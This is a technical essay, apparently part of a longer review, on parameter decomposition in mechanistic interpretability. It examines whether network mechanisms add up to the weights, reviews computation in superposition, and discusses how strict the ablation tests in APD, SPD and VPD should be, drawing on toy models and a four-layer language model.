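His simplest example uses the three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a network multiplies every activation in the plane by five, using the matrix 5I. The natural way to divide this matrix is to give each feature its own part, 5vvᵀ, where v is the feature's direction.

| Matrix | Top left | Top right and bottom left | Bottom right |
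|---|---|---|---|
| Part for feature 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Part for feature 2 | 1.25 | −2.17 | 3.75 |
| Part for feature 3 | 1.25 | 2.17 | 3.75 |
| Sum of the parts | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| The network's matrix | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each part works perfectly alone, but the parts add up to a matrix 1.5 times as large as it should be. Shrinking every part by a third corrects the sum, but the part for feature 1 then multiplies that feature by only 3.33. The missing 1.67 has to come from the other two parts, so every input needs all three.

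The false decomposition of the identity into eight lines failed in the same way, but those lines were arbitrary, while the directions here belong to features that the network represents. The same features don't cause this failure in the three-row matrix that reads each of them separately, because each part of that matrix writes to its own output. In 5I, all three parts write into the same plane.

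Heimersheim agrees with APD's treatment of 5I as one component. A plane could hold 100 million feature directions, and describing the matrix's four numbers as 100 million parts would be absurdly long. The example shows that a network can have three features and only one mechanism acting on them, not that the method fails. There won't always be a separate part for every feature.

### Neurons with several inputs

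His more serious doubt is about neurons. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), and the network uses its response to x₁ for one purpose and its response to x₂ for another. If x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0, the output is 0. If x₂ rises to 0.3, the output becomes 0.2. The increase in x₂ lowers the neuron's threshold for responding to x₁ from 0.5 to 0.2, so removing the weight on x₂ changes how the neuron responds to x₁. In a neuron with hundreds of active inputs, each could affect the response to every other. The weights would have to be quite unusual for each mechanism to work regardless of which others are present.

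The early toy models didn't test this. In the toy model of superposition and in a small hand-built network from the APD paper, each weight belongs to exactly one component, so there is little to separate. Neurons in real models probably serve several mechanisms at once.

There is a little evidence that the worst case doesn't occur, though Bushnaq and colleagues call it far from definitive. In a preliminary analysis of their four-layer language model, they found that VPD's subcomponents seem to interact at neurons in simpler ways than they could. They suspect the ablation requirement causes this, because it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if many of them interact.

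### Removing mechanisms and adding them up

Heimersheim distinguishes weight linearity from a weaker property called mechanistic faithfulness, an idea he credits to Lucius Bushnaq. A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if removing some of its parts always matches a real change to the original network's weights. For a network with three mechanisms, A, B and C, there must be weights θ_AB for a network with only A and B, weights θ_A for a network with only A, and so on for every combination. Weight linearity also requires that

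θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

Removing A then means subtracting the same vector whether or not B and C are still there.

Every ablation can correspond to a possible network even when the mechanisms don't add up to the network's weights. Suppose tasks A and B both rely on one weight with a value of 1. The weights for A alone and the weights for B alone both include it, so adding them gives 2 where the network has 1. A decomposition can fix this by making the shared weight a separate part that both tasks need. That fix isn't available if the weights that A needs after B is removed depend on whether a third task, C, is still there.

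Even the weaker property rules out splitting 5I into three parts. The three directions sum to zero, so v₁ = −v₂ − v₃, and any matrix that multiplies v₂ and v₃ by five must also multiply v₁ by five. So no change to the matrix can remove feature 1 without affecting the other two. A researcher can delete a transcoder's latent for feature 1 only because the transcoder replaces the layer's output without having to match any setting of the layer's weights.

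Trained language models also contain connections that can't easily be separated from the rest. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examines a model completing a word in a capitalised title. The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That connection can only make predictions worse, so it is probably a side effect of packing many useful connections into too few dimensions. A decomposition that adds up to the weights must include such side effects. Shi and colleagues regard separating them from the intended connections as an open question for parameter decomposition.

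### An exact basis or the whole map

A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing SPD argued that requiring the parts to sum to the network's weights leaves SPD with almost no decompositions to find. The commenter said that, on a linear step, SPD returns an exact basis, with one part for each feature, only when there are enough dimensions to tell the features apart exactly. When there are too many features for that, which is when a decomposition would be most useful, it returns the whole map.

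The commenter's example was the toy network that has to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD had divided the matrix feeding the neurons into 100 parts and left the matrix reading from them whole. The 100 features reach the neurons through a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, where each has a random direction vᵢ. That is more than enough room. For every feature there is a vector wᵢ whose inner product is 1 with that feature's direction and 0 with the other 99. On any activation that occurs, a matrix W therefore does the same as

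Σ (Wvᵢ)wᵢᵀ

which is a sum of 100 rank-one parts, each of which gives zero unless its feature is present. Nothing in this formula depends on what W does. It would work just as well if W were full of random numbers.

The 100 parts can therefore reflect how the experimenters arranged the inputs as much as anything the network learned. The matrix has only 50 rows, so its rank is at most 50. Rank limited the number of useful parts for the identity matrix, but the general limit for a linear step is the number of dimensions its inputs span, which is 100 here. The features have to share dimensions only at the neurons, where SPD didn't separate them.

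One of SPD's authors replied that networks contain nonlinear functions, and that SPD usually finds many parts in a matrix if the function after it isn't always switched on. In an early run on a tiny language model, SPD found far more live subcomponents in one matrix than the matrix had rows or columns. He called this result very preliminary. The example of 5I also supports the SPD side's view that a map applied to all features alike shouldn't be split.

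*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit similar to his rule that a network can't have more circuits than weights. For a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least about m log m weights and √(m log m) neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features need about 20 million weights but only about 4,500 neurons. So there are always enough weights for every computation to have some of its own. A network's mechanisms could therefore add up exactly to its weights, but the proof doesn't show that they do in trained networks.

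### How circuits can share neurons and still add up

The strongest reply is that researchers have designed networks that compute in superposition, and the circuits in these networks do add up to the weights. A network computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, with only a few of the functions in use at a time. Language models probably need this to store facts. A model that stores facts about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps has to respond to first and last names in combination, and it has to do so for far more pairs of names than it has neurons.

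Adler and Shavit credit Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni with raising the problem and showing how a single layer could compute logical ANDs in partial superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) extended this to deep networks. With extra layers that correct errors, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, so a network of width 10,000 could imitate a circuit of width about a million. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) replaced the logic gates with many small neural networks inside a large one. Its calculation of how errors build up over several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected design.

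For example, a layer of four neurons has six different pairs, so it can hold six one-neuron circuits if each circuit keeps copies of its value on its own pair. If only the circuit on neurons 1 and 2 is active, with a value of 1, the layer's activation is (1, 1, 0, 0). The network reads each circuit by averaging the two neurons in its pair. The active circuit reads 1, the four circuits that share one neuron with it read 0.5, and the circuit on neurons 3 and 4 reads 0.

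The readings of 0.5 are false, and the design relies on inactive circuits suppressing small readings. More copies make the false readings smaller. If each circuit has ten copies and no two circuits share more than one neuron, one active circuit adds at most a tenth of its value to another's reading. But false readings from different active circuits add up, so only a few circuits can be active at once. In the example with two copies per circuit, if the circuits on neurons 1 and 2 and on neurons 1 and 3 are both active, the activation is (2, 1, 1, 0), and the inactive circuit on neurons 2 and 3 has a reading of 1.

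The weight matrix between two layers is

W = Σ E_t w_t U_t

with one term for each circuit t. U_t averages the circuit's copies in the earlier layer, w_t is the circuit's own small weight matrix, and E_t copies the result onto the circuit's neurons in the later layer. The large matrix is this sum by definition, even though the circuits share neurons, so weight linearity holds exactly. The approximation is in the circuits' outputs, because each one receives some noise from the others.

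Noise also limits the number of circuits. If the layers have D neurons, each circuit has width d, and z circuits are active at once, then about D²/(z²d²) circuits fit, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 neurons, circuits of width 10, and ten active at once, that is about 10,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so a network can store many more features than it can compute with.

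*Rotations in Superposition* tested the design with a network whose weights were set by hand to rotate many pairs of numbers. It worked when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the layer. But the circuits need to share neurons only if Td is greater than D, so the network can work with shared neurons only if the layer is more than about 250 times as wide as a circuit. That left little room for superposition in a network small enough to run on a laptop.

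These designs prove that circuits can overlap and still add up to the network's weights, but they are weaker evidence about what training produces. The SPD author said he had been unable to find a general design without weight linearity, but people have explored only a few designs. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a noiseless design that works on a different principle from the earlier ones, so there may be others nobody has thought of.

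Trained networks don't always resemble the designs either. The designs mostly use sparse weights, so that each circuit connects to few neurons, but *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network trained to compute ANDs, found dense circuits, possibly because the network had too little noise. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, so a network with one layer of neurons doesn't have to suppress them. Linda Linsefors, who worked on the corrected design, trained some one-layer networks and found that their circuits connected sparsely to neurons only when she added noise to the inputs. She describes this result as very preliminary.

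### The reassessment of an early test

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) concluded that the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, which was supposed to be a trained example of computation in superposition, probably isn't one. Heimersheim supervised the project.

The residual stream carries xᵢ forward, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU(xᵢ) part of each output. A simple solution gives each neuron one function and ignores the other 50. When xᵢ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half of them gives an average of 1/12 per feature, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, at about 0.06. The natural explanation was that each neuron helped compute several functions.

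But the random directions in the residual stream aren't exactly perpendicular, so a small amount of every feature leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons can lower the error by cancelling some of this leakage. Bhagat and colleagues built a simpler, equivalent network in which they could control the leakage directly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here yᵢ is the target output and the matrix M sets how much of each feature leaks into the others. With M at zero, the trained network did no better than the simple solution. As they increased M from zero, the error fell almost in proportion, although very large values raised it again. They also trained a network with leakage, then continued training it without leakage. Its error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above, which suggests that the advantage came from the leakage itself and not just from its effect on training.

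They haven't fully worked out how the network operates, but this is strong evidence against the original explanation. It also weakens the early evidence for parameter decomposition. SPD may have described this network correctly, but success on it doesn't show that SPD can separate computations in superposition. The SPD author agreed that the network was a poorer test than his team had hoped.

He also suggested that training had failed to produce superposition because squared error doesn't penalise a few large errors heavily enough compared with the many small ones that sharing neurons causes. Suppose a network can either compute one function exactly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so training leads the network to ignore one function. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the totals are 1 and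 0.82, so sharing neurons gives the lower total.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the residual connection that had caused the leakage and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and the network identifies the feature from that set. When the researchers moved one feature's activation strengths onto a second feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. Given the set of neurons for each feature, three numbers were enough to reproduce the network with a loss 1.13 times the original.

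This network is one of the first to learn computation in superposition through training, and researchers now understand most of how it works. It resembles the designs by Hänni and colleagues, but the paper describes the match as suggestive rather than exact because those designs compute logical ANDs.

### What would test the assumption

If some overlapping mechanisms don't add up to the network's weights, parameter decomposition can't separate them, because the separate parts would fail the ablation test. Training could keep them together as one broad part or divide them into pieces that are all necessary on nearly every input. Adding capacity wouldn't separate the mechanisms in either case. The number of parts would stay steady, as it would if the method had found the right mechanisms, but the method would have avoided feature splitting by leaving features merged.

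Merging doesn't fully explain VPD's results on the four-layer language model, because only about 2% of the live subcomponents are active at a time and many respond to narrow patterns. But the decomposition reproduces the model imperfectly, and the missing behaviour could involve mechanisms that don't add up to the weights.

A planned test of APD and SPD uses the network trained on fourth powers. It is a much better test than the original, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter's objection. The input space still has enough dimensions for all 100 features, so the formula for an exact basis guarantees that the matrix feeding the neurons can be divided into 100 parts. SPD would probably leave the other matrix, a linear map from the 50 neurons, whole again. Finding 100 parts and one whole map would be consistent with weight linearity, but it would be weak evidence for it.

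A harder test needs features that already overlap when they reach the neurons. The commenter proposed one based on how GPT-2 recognises familiar pairs of tokens. The activation contains one vector for each token in the pair, and the MLP has to produce a particular output for each familiar pair. There are more of these pairs than the residual stream has dimensions. The SPD author initially guessed that SPD should divide the matrix feeding the neurons into one part per pair, each active only for that pair. The exact-basis formula can't supply that many parts, so finding them would be good evidence that the mechanisms add up to the network's weights.

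*Computation in Superposition*, a blog post about a similar task, describes a network built by hand to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, and a trained network that uses partly the same mechanism. Researchers could decompose both with SPD or VPD. If the method recovered the parts of the handmade network but returned broad parts for the trained one, the likely explanation would be that the trained network's mechanisms don't add up to its weights, though the search could also have failed.

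To tell those two explanations apart, researchers could use the design in *Circuits in Superposition 2* to build networks with several layers and known circuits, then give VPD only the summed weights and gradually increase the number of circuits per neuron. They could also build a network whose mechanisms don't add up to its weights, for example by making the correct threshold for one circuit depend on which others are present. Decomposing it would show whether a failure of weight linearity produces a visible reconstruction error or a tidy set of parts that are too broad.

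## How strict the ablation requirement should be

Parameter decomposition relies on the ablation test to expose parts that don't belong to the network. Invented parts, such as the lookup table with one part for each training input, pass the test if it is too easy. But a very hard test rejects decompositions that describe the network correctly, because a search over masks can combine many individually harmless side effects until the output changes.

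Bushnaq and colleagues found that a training loss with every mask set equal to its causal importance is almost worthless, because near-perfect reconstruction becomes trivial to achieve and doesn't mean that the decomposition has captured more of the model. Random masks are harder to satisfy, but with thousands of independent draws, roughly half of the unneeded weight is present in every test, so training almost never covers the case where nearly all of it is gone. A control run without the adversarial loss did much worse than the main run when the random numbers r were small and the masks removed the unneeded subcomponents almost completely.

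### Adding up harmless interference

The argument against a very strict test comes from networks that compute in superposition. In designs like the one in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, inactive circuits add noise to the active ones. The network tolerates this because the noise from different circuits is unrelated and mostly cancels out. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to call the inactive circuits unnecessary, since the network isn't really using them.

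Suppose that 10,000 inactive circuits each shift one output score by 0.001, up or down at random. With all of them present, the total shift is typically about 0.1, which hardly matters. But a search that can choose any mask can remove the 5,000 or so circuits that lower the score. The score then rises by about 5, which multiplies the odds of that output by about 150. The typical shift grows with the square root of the number of circuits, while the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number itself, so the test would be harder to pass for larger networks.

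To satisfy the strict rule by keeping the worst shift below 0.5, VPD could leave only about 1,000 of the inactive circuits removable and would have to mark the other 9,000 as necessary. The description of this one input would then list thousands of circuits that do nothing useful on it.

Bushnaq and colleagues address this by making the search use the same mask settings for a whole batch of inputs. In the example, the noise has different signs on another input, so the mask that did so much damage on the first input would shift the second input's score by only about 0.07. The most damaging mask shared across 100 inputs with unrelated noise would shift each score by about 0.4. A real flaw in the decomposition would do similar damage on many inputs, so a shared mask could still expose it. The team uses shared masks only for evaluation. In training, each position in the batch has its own settings,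 but they carry over to new text at every step, which also makes them hard to tune to one input.

A trained network may have no clear boundary between noise and useful computation. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines the direct connections between tokens, latents and outputs in a one-layer transformer. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the effects ranged over about ten orders of magnitude, with no gap separating useful connections from unnecessary ones. These connections aren't VPD's subcomponents, and the researchers didn't choose the removals to do as much damage as possible. Still, if subcomponents are similar, any line between necessary and unnecessary parts will depend partly on how much error researchers accept.

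### How robust the decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much damage the search could do to the four-layer language model if it ran for longer. The search could weaken or remove only what VPD had marked as unneeded, and it used the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
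| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 is roughly the effect of lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.29. The text the model generates under those masks still makes some sense. By 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than one that ignores the text, since giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8.

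Taken literally, the requirement fails, because removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts destroys the output. The true worst case may be worse than 40.2, because a search can find damaging masks but can't rule out worse ones, and the team describes its search method as relatively primitive. The number of steps is also an arbitrary unit. A better search would do the same damage in fewer steps, so "robust to 20 steps" describes this search as much as the decomposition.

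Interference probably doesn't explain most of the damage. Noise that differs from text to text should largely average out over 128 texts, but the divergence reached 40. This suggests that the decomposition has systematic flaws, though it isn't conclusive, because noise in a real model may be more similar across texts than in the worked example. Bushnaq and colleagues also think that much higher robustness is achievable.

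The case against feature splitting doesn't require that unneeded parts be removable in every combination. Random masks are enough to expose the false decomposition of the identity map into eight lines, so a decomposition can fail after 160 steps of search and still be free of this kind of splitting. But the figures show that VPD's unneeded parts can't be removed in every combination, so we can't argue from that property that VPD never splits features. A split whose parts interfere with each other only slightly could still go undetected by the masks used in training.

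### Six subcomponents for "her"

The same question arises when researchers explain a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the four-layer model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues retrained only the causal importances, rewarding a high probability for "her" instead of a match to all of the model's predictions. They did this once with the causal importances as masks and once with random and adversarial masks.

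| Masks used to find the circuit | Subcomponents | "Her" with causal importances as masks | "Her" with random masks | "Her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-subcomponent circuit is easy to understand. Four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing one of the four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so the circuit contains parts that matter. But the circuit gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, and the full model gives 41% of its probability to other words. The circuit leaves out whatever produces and suppresses those alternatives.

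A simplified case with only two possible words shows how such a circuit can be enough to produce the output without accounting for the computation. Suppose the six subcomponents put the score for "her" 2 points above the score for "his", which gives "her" a probability of 0.88. Another 100 subcomponents each raise the score for "his" by 0.1, and 100 more each lower it by 0.1.

| The other 200 subcomponents | Lead of "her" over "his" | Probability of "her" |
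|---|---|---|
| All removed | 2 | 0.88 |
| All present | 2 | 0.88 |
| Random masks | usually 1.6 to 2.4 | usually 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Only those that raise "his" present | −8 | 0.0003 |

The 200 subcomponents have no net effect as long as they stay in balance, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit drops them all. But some of them push the network toward "his" and others push it away, so editing only one side would change the output unexpectedly. Random masks also miss this. When the team used only random masks on the real prompt, they found a circuit of 14 subcomponents, but adversarial masks still cut the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

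But the same arithmetic also describes harmless interference. A single input can't show whether the 200 subcomponents are helping to compute whether to predict "his" or just adding noise that happens to cancel out. The search for the princess circuit used only one prompt, so it couldn't share masks between inputs to protect against noise. Some of the 150 subcomponents may be in the circuit only because the search found a way to exploit their noise. A circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 subcomponents and shared 95 with the princess circuit. This overlap suggests that many of them have a consistent function, although two such similar prompts might also produce similar noise.

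Another case in the paper gives better support for the harder test, because we can check the result against the full model. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the circuit's subcomponents in one attention output matrix from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the model relies on them. Removing them from the circuit has a similar effect under the harder test, which uses adversarial masks and lowers the probability to 0.021. With the causal importances as masks, the probability stays at about 1 after the same removal, which doesn't match the full model.

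Bushnaq and colleagues think their results cast doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which rarely search for damaging ablations. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) supports the general worry. It looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The circuits for working out who receives something in a sentence and for completing the documentation of Python functions failed on ordinary inputs. The circuit for comparing numbers did better.

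Circuits can also depend on what researchers substitute for the removed activity. They can use its average, its value on a different prompt, or zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls an arbitrary value for the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built circuits using values from altered prompts, then tested them with averages. Two documentation circuits scored 0.00 and another scored 0.92. Of the circuits found without further training the model, those that still worked under other replacement rules generally kept most of the network. Parameter decomposition removes weights, so it needs no replacement value, but it faces a similar trade-off, with 6 subcomponents under one test and 150 under another.

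### Testing pieces instead of whole components

VPD tests every rank-one subcomponent separately, although the mechanism of interest may be a component made of several. Suppose that on some input, one subcomponent raises an output score by 1 and another lowers it by 1. If they share a mask m, their total effect is m − m = 0, so the whole component is removable. If each has its own mask, the search can remove one and keep the other, which changes the score by 1. VPD would then have to mark both as necessary. A component is removable if every combination of its subcomponents is, but a removable component can contain subcomponents that can't be removed separately.

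Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a logical example of parts that look necessary only when removed one at a time. In a circuit with three nodes, one node carries the input x₂ and the other two both carry x₁. The output is 1 if an odd number of the nodes are 1, so the two copies of x₁ always cancel and the output equals x₂. Removing either copy alone gives wrong answers, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. Both copies are therefore necessary under the ablation rule, even though the smallest circuit that always gives the right output contains neither.

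Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this strictness causes much trouble in practice. They suggest grouping subcomponents during training, so that each group could have a single mask. For linear maps, this wouldn't bring splitting back, as long as the groups were the same on every input. A nonzero group still changes the output for almost every direction of the activation, so the earlier argument applies to groups as well as to single subcomponents. But the grouping method has a setting for group size, which would then affect which subcomponents VPD learns as well as how researchers sort them afterwards.

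### Mechanisms that go missing

A stricter ablation test doesn't help with redundant mechanisms. The softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, is saturated when one score is so far ahead that raising it further barely changes the probabilities. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 16 tokens, and two separate mechanisms each raise the correct token's score by 10. The token's probability is almost exactly 1 with both mechanisms, 0.9993 with one, and 0.06 with neither. VPD can mark one mechanism as necessary and the other as unneeded, which halves the penalty and barely reduces accuracy. No choice of masks can expose the omission, because the search isn't allowed to ablate the mechanism that VPD marked as necessary.

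The small transformer with two redundant attention layers had this problem, and Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a check for it that also applies to other trained models. If a subcomponent has a hidden substitute, removing the subcomponent should have little effect on the full model but much more on a model built only from the necessary parts. They looked for subcomponents whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

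The check found many such cases in the redundant transformer, as expected. The numpy and pandas decomposition of the 12-layer model seemed complete, but the CSS decomposition showed signs that it was missing mechanisms. The check applies to only a small fraction of subcomponents, since most don't meet both conditions, and the authors consider the question far from settled. The question matters most for removing knowledge from a model, because someone who deleted every subcomponent that the decomposition linked to a fact could leave a second copy intact.

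The requirement can therefore be too strict about noise and too lenient about redundancy in the same network. Changing the number of search steps affects only the problem with noise. Finding redundant mechanisms requires a different test that also removes the parts marked as necessary in the decomposition.

### Robustness to the ablations people will perform

Bushnaq and colleagues admit they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. In practice, they suggest asking which ablations someone will want to perform when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. If those ablations are unlikely to include the damaging ones, incomplete robustness may not matter. On this view, the inactive circuits in the interference example are slightly involved in the output. Leaving them out makes the description a little less faithful but much shorter, which is usually a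 good tradeoff.

Goodfire's *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an attempt to destroy the four-layer model's ability to predict German by changing a single number, the scale of one subcomponent labelled as German. About four tokens of German training text were enough to make the model's German predictions no better than chance, with little harm to English. French and Spanish were also almost unaffected, though the training included nothing to protect them. A standard method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights needed 32 tokens and often ruined both languages.

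The edit did harm the model's Italian, probably because the subcomponent is also active on Italian text and its label was wrong. If so, this isn't a failure of the ablation requirement. The most successful version of the edit is more awkward for the requirement because it reversed the subcomponent's sign. VPD's masks run from 0 to 1, so training never tested negative values. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd" also did more than remove parts. Both edits worked, which is encouraging, but they show that people will want to make changes that no ablation test covers.

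For a single planned edit, the practical answer is reasonable but not very demanding, since a researcher can make the edit and test the model. General robustness is more valuable when direct testing is impossible because there are too many combinations or the important inputs are rare. Bushnaq and colleagues accept some failures if they affect only a few inputs. Someone checking whether a model behaves dangerously in unusual situations would find that hard to accept, because those few inputs could be the ones that matter.

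The practical answer is more useful for merging explanations of different inputs, because the relevant combinations are known in advance. Each pair of inputs requires testing only the combination that keeps the parts necessary on either input. A set of 1,000 inputs has about 500,000 pairs, whereas 40 parts can be kept or removed in about a trillion ways. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest concentrating the search on parts that are necessary on other inputs in the same batch, which would test combinations of roughly this kind.

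They also suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no measure of importance with a sliding scale. One decomposition could then give a short description with a few important subcomponents or a longer, more accurate one with many. Researchers would again have to choose a level of detail, but unlike the choice of dictionary size, this choice would change how many subcomponents appear in a description without changing the subcomponents themselves.

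### What would settle the right level

One could repeat the robustness measurements with larger and larger batches sharing a mask. If the damage comes from noise tuned to particular inputs, it should shrink as the batch grows, roughly with the square root of the batch size in the simple example. If the damage stays the same, it reflects real flaws in the decomposition rather than an overly strict test.

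Researchers also need to know whether any level of strictness separates good decompositions from bad ones. They could build networks with known circuits in superposition, then test the correct decomposition and deliberately false ones, such as lookup tables and split versions of the real circuits. If the false ones fail after a few steps of search and the correct one still passes after many more, any search length in between would work. If the two ranges overlap, or the gap closes as the network grows, changing the search length won't be enough and the test itself has to change.

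Hadad and colleagues offer one way to change the ablation requirement. They require a circuit to give nearly the same output for any values in the rest of the network that some input in a chosen range could produce. This would exclude many of the artificial combinations that make interference look dangerous. They also use software that proves the property for the whole range, so the result doesn't depend on how good a search is. So far they have done this for vision models and for activations, and applying it to the weights of a language model would be a large step.

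For feature splitting, a first step that takes much less work is to repeat Goodfire's existing control run, which was trained without adversarial masks, using different numbers of subcomponents. This would show whether the number of live subcomponents still levels off. If it does, random masks are strict enough to prevent splitting in this model, and the harder test is needed only for explaining and editing what the model does.
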